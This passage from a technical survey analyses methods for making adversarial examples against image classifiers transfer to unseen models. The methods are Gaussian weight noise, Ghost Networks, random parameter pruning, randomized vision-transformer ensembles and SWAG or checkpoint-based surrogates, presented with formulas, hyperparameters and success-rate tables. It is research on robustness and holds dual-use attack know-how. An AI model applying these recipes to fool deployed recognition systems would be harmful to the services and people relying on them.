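where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace adds up the curvature along all weight directions. Suppose an image has a high loss only because of the exact values in ŵ. The loss then falls when the weights move, the trace is negative, and the average loss is lower than the loss at ŵ. An attack on the average loss therefore steers away from such images. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, derive a similar curvature term for an attack that sets random weights to zero instead of adding noise. White noise on the gradient has no such effect, since it leaves the average gradient exactly as it was. The control thus shows that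 weight noise does something gradient noise cannot, but it doesn't separate the effect of the covariance from that of the shifted average.

Gubri and colleagues also plotted the loss on planes through an original image and two adversarial examples, one crafted with weight noise and one without. The example crafted with noise lay in a slightly flatter region, where small changes to the image altered the loss less. This fits the idea that noise steers the attack away from sharp loss peaks specific to one network.

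### How far the noise moves the weights

Gubri and colleagues used σ = 0.005 for a ResNet-50 with p = 25,557,032 weights. Each weight moves very little, but the total distance from the trained weights is

$$\lVert e\rVert\approx\sigma\sqrt{p}=0.005\times 5{,}055.4\approx 25.3 .$$

The length of the noise vector hardly varies from draw to draw because there are so many weights. Its standard deviation is about σ/√2, or 0.0035, so the samples lie in a very thin shell around ŵ, and practically none are close to ŵ itself. Any two noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so the two noisy networks are about 25.3 × √2 ≈ 35.8 apart.

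The networks still classify well with noise added to their weights. The averaged prediction of 50 noisy copies was correct on 76.17% of ImageNet test images, compared with 76.14% for the original networks. Averaging could hide weak copies, but Li and colleagues also tested individual copies on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.009, the worst of 100 noisy ResNet-18s classified 90.59% of test images correctly, compared with 91.68% for the network without noise.

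The error of the first-order approximation depends on the length of the whole vector e, which is 25.3, so the small σ that Gubri and colleagues cite to justify the approximation does not by itself make it accurate. The formula σ²JJᵀ is therefore better read as a description of the noise's form than as a precise estimate of its size.

### Choosing σ

Only a narrow range of σ improves transfer. If σ is too small, the noisy networks are nearly identical to the original, and so are their gradients. If σ is too large, the noise destroys what the network has learned, and its gradients no longer point towards changes that would fool a working classifier.

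The trace of H gives a rough idea of how large σ can be before the noise harms the network. Multiplying the trace by σ²/2 estimates how much the noise raises the network's loss on unmodified images. Gubri and colleagues measured a trace of 16,258 for the original ResNet-50, using its loss on 10,000 unmodified training images.

| σ | Distance from the trained weights | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
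| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 5.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 25.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 50.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 101.1 | 3.25 |

The change in the gradient grows in proportion to σ, at least to first order, but the rise in loss grows with σ². Doubling σ from 0.005 to 0.01 therefore doubles the useful variation in the gradient and quadruples the rise in loss. For larger perturbations, this estimate of the loss is too low. When Gubri and colleagues moved the original network a distance of 100 along random directions, its loss rose to about 6.9, the loss of a uniform guess among 1,000 classes.

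If this account is right, a network in a flatter region should tolerate more noise. Gubri and colleagues found that it did when they repeated the experiment around an average of weights collected during further training, where the trace was only 1,837. The best σ there was 0.01, twice the value for the original network. The estimated rise in loss at that setting is 0.09, less than half the rise for the original network at σ = 0.005.

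In their follow-up paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) set σ to 0.006 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, close to Gubri and colleagues' 0.005. The best value for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.012, so an attacker cannot assume that one setting suits every network and dataset.

Choosing σ also takes some knowledge that a real attacker might lack. Gubri and colleagues selected a single value for all targets using 2,000 images from the training set, separate from the test images. But they still judged the candidate values by their success against the eight networks that later served as targets. Li and colleagues report their CIFAR-10 results at the value that did best in a sweep against their targets, which makes those results slightly optimistic. Without access to the target, an attacker would have to tune σ on other networks and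 hope that the best value also works well on the target.

Using the same σ for every weight is crude, because noise of 0.005 barely alters a weight of 0.2 but can cancel or double a weight of 0.005. The most sensitive parts of the network therefore limit how large σ can be, even if other parts could tolerate much more noise. Noise shaped by how the weights moved during training avoids this limit.

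### The cost of refreshing batch normalization

Small changes to many weights add up. A filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 512 channels has 4,608 weights. If its inputs are all about 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on each weight typically shifts the filter's output by 0.005 × √4,608 ≈ 0.34. Inputs differ between images, so the noise changes both the mean and the spread of the output, and the refresh has to correct both.

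Gubri and colleagues refresh each noisy network on a tenth of the training set, as in their 2020 experiments. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so each weight sample takes about 128,000 forward passes. Fifty samples take about 6.4 million, equal to five full passes over the training set.

The refresh takes little computation compared with training a surrogate. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so five forward-only passes over the data are equivalent to about 1.7 passes of ordinary training. The original ResNet-50 needed 130. But the refresh takes about 21 times as much computation as crafting adversarial examples for 2,000 images in 50 steps, which requires 100,000 gradient computations, equivalent to about 300,000 forward passes. The attack would match the refresh only at about 43,000 images. Most comparisons count only backward passes,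 so they omit the refresh.

The computation required also limits how random the attack can be. New noise for every image would mean 6.4 million forward passes per image, so the attacker has to reuse one set of noisy networks for all images. When Gubri and colleagues tuned σ, even 50 copies per value took too much compute, so they used ten and cycled through them.

Li and colleagues describe their attack as drawing new networks at every step, as if from an infinite supply. This is practical only if each draw takes very little compute, and refreshing the statistics on a tenth of ImageNet for each draw would take too much. If their noisy networks kept the old statistics, the high accuracy of their CIFAR-10 samples suggests that the refresh is unnecessary for that network at σ = 0.009. Neither group compares transfer with and without a refresh, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

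### Transfer success rates

Gubri and colleagues crafted adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight target models classified correctly. They used 50 attack steps and perturbation budgets of 4/255 in the L∞ norm and 3 in the L2 norm. The table gives averages over three runs, each with a different ResNet-50 surrogate and different images.

| Target | L∞, original weights | L∞, noisy weights | L2, original weights | L2, noisy weights |
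|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 60.6% | 53.9% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 40.5% | 37.9% | 55.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8% | 39.9% | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5% | 44.4% | 40.5% | 59.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 34.5% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 22.7% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| Inception-v1 | 10.4% | 13.9% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

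Noise raised the success rate on every target and in both norms. In the L∞ attack, the gain ranged from 1.3 percentage points on Inception-v3 to 15.3 on ResNet-50. The relative gains varied much less, from 25% to 41% in the L∞ attack and from 38% to 52% in the L2 attack. Noise thus seems to multiply the surrogate's existing success rate on each target by a similar factor, leaving targets that the original network rarely fooled still hard to fool. The L∞ gain on Inception-v3 is uncertain, because it is about as large as the variation between runs.

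Randomly resizing the image at each step, with no change to the weights, also adds variety, and it beat weight noise on all eight targets in both norms. It used the same number of backward passes and needed no refresh. In the same L∞ experiment, it reached 75.0% on ResNet-50 and 15.2% on Inception-v3.

Li and colleagues obtained larger gains on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, their surrogate was a ResNet-18, and they ran I-FGSM for 20 steps with a budget of 4/255. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50, 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. They averaged the results over ten runs, excluding targets with the same architecture as the surrogate.

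| I-FGSM, noise without fine-tuning | Original weights | Noisy weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 12.70% | 19.61% |
| CIFAR-10: VGG-19 | 37.51% | 52.30% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNeXt | 57.95% | 75.38% |
| CIFAR-10: average of six targets | 43.06% | 57.36% |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 12.80% | 27.04% |
| ImageNet: Inception-v3 | 15.60% | 31.04% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 29.18% | 55.62% |
| ImageNet: average of ten targets | 27.69% | 51.06% |

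The CIFAR-10 rates cover the whole test set, including any images a target misclassified without an attack. This raises both columns a little. The ImageNet rates come from 5,000 images that the targets classified correctly.

On ResNet-152, the two groups started from almost the same success rate, 29.6% and 29.18%, but noise raised it by 10.9 points in one case and 26.4 in the other. The groups used different perturbation budgets, step sizes and surrogates. The number of weight samples per step may also matter. In their follow-up, Li and colleagues averaged the loss over five samples at every step. If they did the same in the first paper, part of the gain came from the extra backward passes.

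The follow-up also used harder targets, ten ImageNet models that included four vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. With the same budget of 8/255, I-FGSM on the original ResNet-50 fooled them 20.47% of the time on average. Weight noise raised this to about 28%, a gain of less than eight points, compared with more than 23 on the older, purely convolutional set. Adding noise to the image as well brought the average to 45.09%.

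## Randomly masking or rescaling parts of the network

An attacker can also vary a trained network by multiplying parts of it by random numbers instead of adding Gaussian noise. Multiplying by zero removes a weight or connection, and multiplying by a number near one strengthens or weakens it. If an attacker sets each weight θᵢ to zero with probability p, the standard deviation of that weight is |θᵢ|√(p(1−p)). With p = 0.05, that is 0.044 for a weight of 0.2 and 0.001 for a weight of 0.005, whereas isotropic noise has the same standard deviation for both.

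### Ghost Networks

Yingwei Li and colleagues introduced Ghost Networks in 2018. A ghost network is a random variant of one trained network that the attacker creates for a single attack step, without training or storing it. For networks without skip connections, they used dropout, which sets random parts of the signal inside the network to zero:

$$x_{l+1}=f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l\odot x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right).$$

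Here x_l is the signal entering layer l, and each entry of the mask r_l is 1 with probability 1 − Λ and otherwise 0. Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average signal unchanged. The method applies dropout throughout the network because switching on only the existing dropout layers did not help transfer in preliminary tests.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. For these networks, the attack rescales each skip connection by a random factor:

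$$x_{l+1}=\lambda_l x_l+F(x_l,W_l),\qquad \lambda_l\sim U[1-\Lambda,\,1+\Lambda].$$

The factors multiply along the network, so deeper networks tolerate less rescaling per block. Yingwei Li and colleagues chose Λ so that accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 10%, which gave 0.22 for ResNet-50 (16 blocks), 0.16 for ResNet-101 (33 blocks) and 0.12 for ResNet-152 (50 blocks). The product of all the factors in a network then has a standard deviation of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.52 respectively, so the three networks tolerate nearly the same total distortion.

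As with Gaussian noise, one altered network is a worse surrogate than the original. An I-FGSM attack that used the same ghost of ResNet-50 at all ten steps succeeded 8.4% of the time on unseen targets, about half the rate of the original network. Drawing new ghosts at each step works better than reusing them. Averaging over ten new ghosts per step reached 35.9%, compared with 28.8% for reusing the same ten, with the same amount of computation.

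Yingwei Li and colleagues also compared ghosts with three independently trained ResNet-50s. With three passes per step, the three networks reached an average success rate of 33.6%, and 30 ghosts of one of them reached 38.3%. Thirty ghosts made from all three reached 41.1%, so independent training still helped. The ghosts' predictions differed from one another at least as much as the independent networks' predictions did. But each ghost was less accurate than the network it came from, so part of that difference probably came from ordinary mistakes.

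Later tests of Ghost Networks conflict. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) added random skip factors to a targeted attack from ResNet-50. Success rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3. Su and colleagues combined Ghost Networks with random image resizing and reached an average of 29.7% over 16 targets, compared with 42.0% for resizing alone. The resizing-only attack used five passes per step, while the ghost attack used one new network per step. This difference explains only part of the gap, because resizing alone still reached 37.5% with one pass per step and 300 steps. The rescaling strength or other implementation details may explain the rest.

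### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Dropout has a Bayesian interpretation based on variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest distribution q from a simpler family. To find q, one minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[-\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term measures how badly networks drawn from q fit the training labels, and the second measures how far q is from the prior. Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting every weight applied to its output to zero. Dropout therefore defines a family of distributions in which each column of a weight matrix is either kept or set to zero. Training with dropout draws a new mask for every batch and lowers the loss, which reduces the first term, while weight decay roughly corresponds to the second. After this training, each random mask gives an approximate sample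 from the posterior.

This argument requires the network to have been trained with the same masks. In ghost networks, the attacker adds the masks after training and chooses their strength based on how much accuracy the network loses, so there is no reason to expect the resulting distribution to be close to the posterior. The theory fits the random skip factors even less well, because they multiply connections whose strength was fixed at one during training, and the posterior over the trained weights doesn't describe them.

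The interpretation has weaknesses even for a network trained with dropout. A posterior narrows as training data accumulate, but a fixed dropout rate keeps removing the same share of units. All the masked networks also come from one set of trained weights, so they don't represent the other solutions that training might have found. Finally, the distribution q puts positive probability on weights of exactly zero, which makes its KL divergence from a continuous prior infinite. The usual derivation avoids this by replacing the exact values with very narrow Gaussians.

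*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains Ghost Networks through interactions between pixel changes rather than Bayesian statistics. An interaction is the effect that several pixel changes have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Earlier work by the same team proved that dropout weakens interactions, and the paper extends the argument to skip factors. An attack that depends less on exact combinations of pixel changes may transfer better to another network.

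### Evidence that attacks rely on a few weights

*RaPA*, short for Random Parameter Pruning Attack, starts from the idea that adversarial examples transfer poorly because they depend on a small share of the surrogate's weights. Su and colleagues defined the importance of a weight as

$$I(\theta_i)=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2,$$

which indicates how much the loss on an adversarial example would change if the weight were zero. Because second derivatives are expensive, they estimated this as the square of the weight times its gradient. They crafted targeted examples on a ResNet-50, removed 0.5% of its weights and tested the examples on the pruned network.

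| Attack | Full surrogate | Least important 0.5% removed | Most important 0.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (DI) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 16.0% |
| Resizing, then restoring the size (RDI) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 28.6% |
| Mixing in features of clean images (CFM) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 51.3% |
| RaPA | 98.2% | 98.0% | 64.5% |

Removing these weights may also damage the network's ordinary predictions, so the large drops don't by themselves prove that the attacks rely too heavily on them. Su and colleagues give no accuracy on unmodified images for the pruned networks. In a separate test, they masked the most important 1% of weights during the attack, and average transfer success fell to 0.2%, which they attribute to the surrogate losing its own ability. The differences between attacks are better evidence, since the same share of weights was removed for each attack.

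Su and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the weights were in importance. It was lowest for RaPA, at 0.08, compared with 0.19 for CFM and 0.32 for DI. However, Admix, an attack that mixes in images of other classes, scored 0.12 and transferred less well than CFM, so more equal importance does not always mean better transfer. They applied an exponential function to the importance values before calculating the coefficient. If the values are all small, their exponentials are all close to one, and the coefficient is near zero however unequal the values are.

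### Random parameter pruning

RaPA removes weights at random, which avoids the computation needed to find the important ones. At each step, it creates S masked copies of the surrogate, averages their gradients and updates the image. Every copy has a new mask, which sets each selected weight to zero independently with probability p. The main experiments used S = 5, with p = 0.05 for ResNet-50 and between 0.01 and 0.04 for other surrogates.

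Su and colleagues argue that random masks penalize reliance on important weights. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to θᵢ, and Hᵢᵢ the second derivative. Since a mask changes θᵢ by −θᵢ with probability p, the expected loss for small p is approximately

$$L(\theta)-p\sum_i g_i\theta_i+\frac{p}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\theta_i^2 .$$

The last sum is the total importance of all the weights. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class, so it also tends to keep this sum low. Su and colleagues drop the middle term because p is small, but both correction terms are proportional to p. The middle term is the effect of shrinking every selected weight by a fraction p, so their attack combines the importance penalty with a slightly shrunken surrogate. Dividing the remaining weights by 1 − p, as Ghost Networks does for dropout, would remove the middle term.

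By default, the attack masks the linear layers and the trained scales and shifts of the normalization layers, but not the convolutions. The table shows average success over 16 targets for a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Masked layers | Share of ResNet-50's weights | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 0.2% | 72.1% |
| Final linear layer | 8.0% | 41.1% |
| Convolutions | 91.8% | 65.1% |
| Normalization and linear | 8.2% | 72.4% |
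| All | 100% | 69.2% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, nearly all the benefit comes from masking the normalization layers, which have only about 53,000 weights. Setting a channel's scale to zero replaces its signal with a constant, so the best version of the attack is close to dropout on whole channels, although its name implies that it removes weights throughout the network. In a vision transformer, the linear layers matter more. Masking them alone gave 63.9%, compared with 58.6% for the normalization layers alone and 65.2% for both.

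Raising the masking probability p, like raising σ for Gaussian noise, makes the copies' predictions differ more but lowers their accuracy. For ResNet-50, the attack success rate peaked at p = 0.05, and values from 0.03 to 0.07 beat every competing attack by more than two percentage points.

Other attacks remove only the less important weights. Wang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, prune only weights with small absolute values so that each copy keeps its essential connections. They report gains of up to 7.0% on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. In the tests by Su and colleagues, this attack averaged 48.0% on the 16 targets. MUP, which masks convolutional weights with low estimated importance, averaged about 57%, while random masks on the convolutions reached 65.1%. These results fit the idea that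 important weights should sometimes be unavailable to the attack, but they are not a clean test because the attacks may also remove different shares of the weights.

### Results for targeted attacks

Su and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran 1,000 steps with five backward passes each, or 5,000 backward passes per image. They also used momentum and averaged gradients over shifted images. The competing attacks also used five passes per step. One group of targets contained ten convolutional networks, and the other contained five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts.

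| Surrogate | Convolutional targets: best competitor | Convolutional targets: RaPA | Transformers and CLIP: best competitor | Transformers and CLIP: RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 89.0% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.6% | 86.0% | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 54.9% | 68.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| ViT | 40.1% | 51.2% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

Each surrogate is also one of the targets in its own group, which raises that group's average. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gain is largest on targets with a different kind of architecture. More surrogates reduce RaPA's advantage. With five convolutional surrogates, RaPA reached 63.3% on the transformers and CLIP, compared with 60.7% for CFM. With ResNet-50 alone, the rates were 45.0% and 32.2%.

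RaPA's advantage also holds with newer surrogates. With ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network with 198 million weights, RaPA averaged 46.4% on the convolutional targets and 56.7% on the transformers and CLIP, compared with 20.6% and 28.4% for CFM. For untargeted attacks, CFM averaged 98.2% at this budget, which left almost no room for improvement.

### The effect of a larger attack budget

In Su and colleagues' experiments, increasing the attack from 300 steps with one pass each to 500 steps with five passes each raised average success over the 16 targets from 54.5% to 70.4%. They report this as a 15.9% increase, meaning percentage points; the relative increase is 29%.

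| Steps and passes per step | Total passes per image | RaPA | CFM | RDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 54.5% | 59.2% | 37.5% |
| 500 × 5 | 2,500 | 70.4% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| 1,500 × 10 | 15,000 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 41.6% |

CFM beats RaPA with 300 passes but loses to it with 2,500. Random masks probably need more passes because each gradient reflects one randomly masked copy of the network, and averaging over many copies reduces the influence of any single mask. Comparing one attack at 300 passes with another at 2,500 can therefore create a gap larger than RaPA's 11.7-point lead on the transformers and CLIP. Even when both attacks get the same number of passes, a comparison can mislead if it tests only one such number.

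These results cannot show whether masking works better than Gaussian noise. Su and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise, and the experiments that did used untargeted attacks, perturbation budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, and far fewer passes. The Ghost Networks experiments were also untargeted and used a budget of 8/255, but they took ten steps instead of 50 and included targets trained to resist attacks.

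### Choosing the strength by Bayesian optimization

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, randomize four vision transformers at once. A transformer uses attention scores to decide how much each image patch influences the others, and several attention heads compute separate sets of scores. The attack makes three variants of each surrogate:

- Head dropping sets all the scores of a random selection of heads to zero. Each head has probability τ of being dropped.
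- Score scaling multiplies every attention score by a random factor between s − ξ and s + ξ.
- Feature mixing shuffles the output of a feed-forward block and blends it with the original output, giving the shuffled version a share ρ.

Bayesian optimization chooses τ, s, ξ and ρ. For each variant, the search tries a strength, crafts adversarial examples on the variant and measures how often they fool the other three surrogates. It runs 50 trials in all, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose each new strength. The model's uncertainty is about how transfer success depends on the strength. The search never calculates the probability of a set of network weights given the training data, so the variants are not samples from a posterior over weights.

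The search is a practical way to tune an attack without access to the target, because the other surrogates stand in for it. It took 2.7 times as much computation as attacking 1,000 images, but the attacker runs it only once.

Cao and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They averaged the results over four base attacks, including I-FGSM and its momentum variant. The full method also gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss and triples the step size.

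| Method | Transformer targets | Convolutional and hybrid targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Larger steps only | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Reweighting and larger steps | 89.2% | 66.9% |
| Random variants only | 93.4% | 78.8% |
| Full method | 98.4% | 88.3% |

The random variants added 21.4 points on the convolutional and hybrid targets when the other two changes were already in place. Each step used three variants of each surrogate and two random draws of each variant, so it took 24 backward passes, compared with four for the plain ensemble.

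On the same targets, the full method beat SMER, the strongest earlier ensemble attack in the comparison, by 15.3 points. However, SMER used the ordinary step size, and larger steps alone had raised the plain ensemble by 17.4 points. With random variants but no larger steps or reweighting, the method beat SMER by 5.8 points. The attack itself needed about a third of SMER's computation, but including the search made the total for 1,000 images about 20% higher.

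## Sampling from a Gaussian fitted to training checkpoints

Isotropic noise has the same variance for every weight, but training moves some weights much more than others. These movements can be tracked through checkpoints, which are copies of all the network's weights saved during training. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which fits a Gaussian to checkpoints and draws weight samples from it. SWAG was designed to improve networks' uncertainty estimates, and Gubri and colleagues used its samples as surrogates in 2020.

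### The algorithm

SWAG builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA continues SGD from a pretrained network at a constant learning rate and averages the weights along the way. Ordinary training tends to end near the edge of a region of good solutions, while the average lies closer to the middle. SWAG also measures how the weights vary around that average:

1. Start from the pretrained weights and run SGD at a constant learning rate, high enough to keep the weights moving.
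2. At regular intervals, take a checkpoint θᵢ and update two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares.
3. Subtract the running average of the weights from the checkpoint and store the difference as a column of a matrix D̂. Keep only the last K columns.
4. After T checkpoints, compute the mean and covariance of the Gaussian.

The mean and the two parts of the covariance are

$$\theta_{\text{SWA}}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i^2-\theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\Big),\qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\hat D\hat D^{\top},$$

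where the squares apply to each weight separately. The diagonal part contains each weight's own variance. The low-rank part also contains the correlations between weights, but it covers at most K directions in weight space. SWAG gives the Gaussian the covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank), and a weight sample is

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2 .$$

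The vector z₁ contains one standard normal number per weight, and z₂ contains K standard normal numbers. The z₁ term moves every weight independently, while the z₂ term adds a random mixture of the stored deviations. Each sample then needs new batch-normalization statistics. Maddox and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were clearly worse without them.

The low-rank form keeps the method's memory use manageable. A full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 would have about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ entries. With K = 20, the deviations contain 511 million numbers, or about 2 gigabytes at four bytes each.

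### A worked example

Suppose one weight has the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 at four checkpoints. Its mean is 1.05 and the mean of its squares is 1.115, so its variance is 1.115 − 1.05² = 0.0125. The diagonal term uses half of that variance, 0.00625, so its standard deviation is 0.079.

The running average at the four checkpoints is 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.05, so the stored deviations are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.15. This example leaves out the pretrained weights, which the published pseudocode counts as a first value. The low-rank variance is (0.1² + 0.15²)/3 = 0.0108. Half the sum of the two variances is 0.0117, which gives a standard deviation of 0.108, close to the checkpoints' 0.112. The factor of one half avoids counting the weight's variance twice, since both parts of the covariance include it. Maddox and colleagues tried several factors on one network, and 0.5 and 0.25 worked best.

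If a second weight has the values 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, it falls whenever the first weight rises, and the two always add up to 2.0. If the network's output depends on this sum, the low-rank term leaves the output unchanged because the stored deviations of the two weights cancel. The diagonal term keeps each weight within its usual range but moves the two independently, which changes their sum with a standard deviation of 0.112.

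### How well the Gaussian fits

Maddox and colleagues used Mandt and colleagues' theory to calculate the learning rate that best matches the posterior, and found it about ten times too large to use for the networks they tested. The loss also violated the theory's assumption of a quadratic bowl. At the end of training, its curvature ranged from 3,580 in the steepest direction to −272 in another, where the loss curved downwards. In practice, the learning rate is therefore a setting to tune.

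The fit was much better in the directions that the checkpoints covered. When Maddox and colleagues moved a network's weights along the main directions of the SWAG covariance, the loss rose slowly where the checkpoints had varied a lot and quickly where they had varied little. A diagonal covariance had almost no variance along these directions. Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to underestimate the spread in random directions, since the checkpoints cover only a tiny part of weight space. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that the distribution also depends on the solution from which SGD starts. SWAG therefore describes only the region around one solution and leaves out others that training could have reached.

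The table shows how the low-rank part affected a ResNet-152's predictions on ImageNet. Negative log-likelihood is the average loss on test images, and calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Weights used | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights only (SWA) | 78.92% | 0.868 | 0.061 |
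| Samples, diagonal covariance | 78.96% | 0.858 | 0.057 |
| Samples, diagonal plus low-rank | 79.08% | 0.821 | 0.028 |

The low-rank part halved the calibration error but hardly changed the accuracy. It did not always help. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the diagonal covariance gave a slightly lower negative log-likelihood (0.108 against 0.112). None of these measures involves the gradient with respect to the image, which an attack uses, so they cannot show which covariance makes the better surrogate.

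### SWAG samples as surrogates

Gubri and colleagues included SWAG among the six training techniques they compared in 2020. They used these settings:

| Setting | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | PreResNet-110 |
| Passes over the data before collection | 130 | 160 |
| Passes during collection | 10 | 140 |
| Learning rate during collection | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Rank K | 20 | 20 |
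| Largest number of samples | 50 | 50 |
| Training images used to refresh batch normalization | a random 10% | all |

Gubri and colleagues stopped at 50 samples, one for each step of the attack. On ImageNet, the ten extra passes add about 8% to the computation needed to train the original network, not counting the batch-normalization refresh. On CIFAR-10, further samples helped only erratically after about 17, which they attributed to correlations between samples.

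An attacker who has enough checkpoints from the original training run can fit the Gaussian without further training. Li and colleagues point this out but note that such checkpoints are normally unavailable. People who publish a network usually release only its final weights.

Researchers have since used SWAG for related tasks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2024) uses both parts of the covariance in a transfer attack on classifiers that recognise actions from the positions of a person's joints. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) uses SWAG for membership inference, which tries to find out whether a model's training data included a given record. Such attacks usually compare the model with independently trained reference models, but this method samples the reference models from a SWAG distribution. The distribution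 covers only the adapter, a small set of weights added to a large model that handles images and text.

### Checkpoints against isotropic noise

SWAG changes both the centre and the shape of the distribution, so comparing it with noise around the original network cannot show which change matters. Gubri and colleagues tested the two changes separately in *LGV*. They collected 40 checkpoints of a ResNet-50 over ten more epochs of training at a learning rate of 0.05, fifty times the rate in their SWAG experiment on ImageNet. These checkpoints therefore probably vary much more than SWAG's would.

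There is a simple reason why the averaged weights make a good centre. As before, let g(θ) be the gradient with respect to the image for weights θ, and let J describe how it changes with the weights. To first order, the average gradient over K checkpoints is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g(\theta_k)\approx g(\theta_{\text{SWA}})+J\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\theta_k-\theta_{\text{SWA}})=g(\theta_{\text{SWA}}),$$

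because the deviations from an average sum to zero. One network with the averaged weights therefore roughly reproduces the average gradient of all the checkpoints. In the L∞ attack, this network alone fooled another ResNet-50 84.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the original network.

The shape of the weight distribution accounts for a further gain. Adding isotropic noise to the averaged weights raised transfer success by an average of 6.9 percentage points across eight targets and both norms. Attacking the 40 checkpoints themselves, one per step, raised it by another 16.1 points on average. This second gain ranged from 4.3 points on ResNet-50 to 29.2 points on Inception-v1, both in the L2 attack.

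Gubri and colleagues attacked each checkpoint on its own and found that the original network was generally the better surrogate. The advantage of using the checkpoints together must therefore come from how they differ from one another.

To find out whether the exact checkpoints matter, they drew new weights at random from the subspace that the deviations span:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k(\theta_k-\theta_{\text{SWA}}),\qquad z_k\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

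Apart from its scale, this is SWAG's low-rank term without the diagonal term. As printed, the formula would place the samples about √40 ≈ 6.3 times as far from the average as a typical checkpoint is. The networks would probably not work after such large changes, so the experiment presumably used a smaller scale. The table gives the success rates for the L∞ attack.

| Target | Isotropic noise | Random weights in the subspace | Checkpoints |
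|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 71.9% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 70.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | 69.2% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 50.0% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| VGG-19 | 47.4% | 65.7% | 67.8% |
| Inception-v1 | 34.9% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 13.4% | 23.5% | 25.6% |

Across both norms, the random weights in the subspace were only 1.45 points worse than the checkpoints and 14.7 points better than isotropic noise. A Gaussian can therefore replace the checkpoints with only a small drop in performance, provided it has their covariance. The drop was largest on the Inception networks, which differ most from the surrogate.

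### Which directions matter

Gubri and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the checkpoints vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They projected the checkpoints onto the first C components and attacked the projected networks. Every checkpoint becomes the averaged weights when C = 0, and the projection leaves the checkpoints unchanged when all the components are kept.

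When the target was another ResNet-50, transfer success rose almost in proportion to the share of variance the components covered. On Inception-v3, each component raised transfer success by about the same amount, regardless of how much variance it covered. Results for DenseNet-201 and VGG-19 fell in between.

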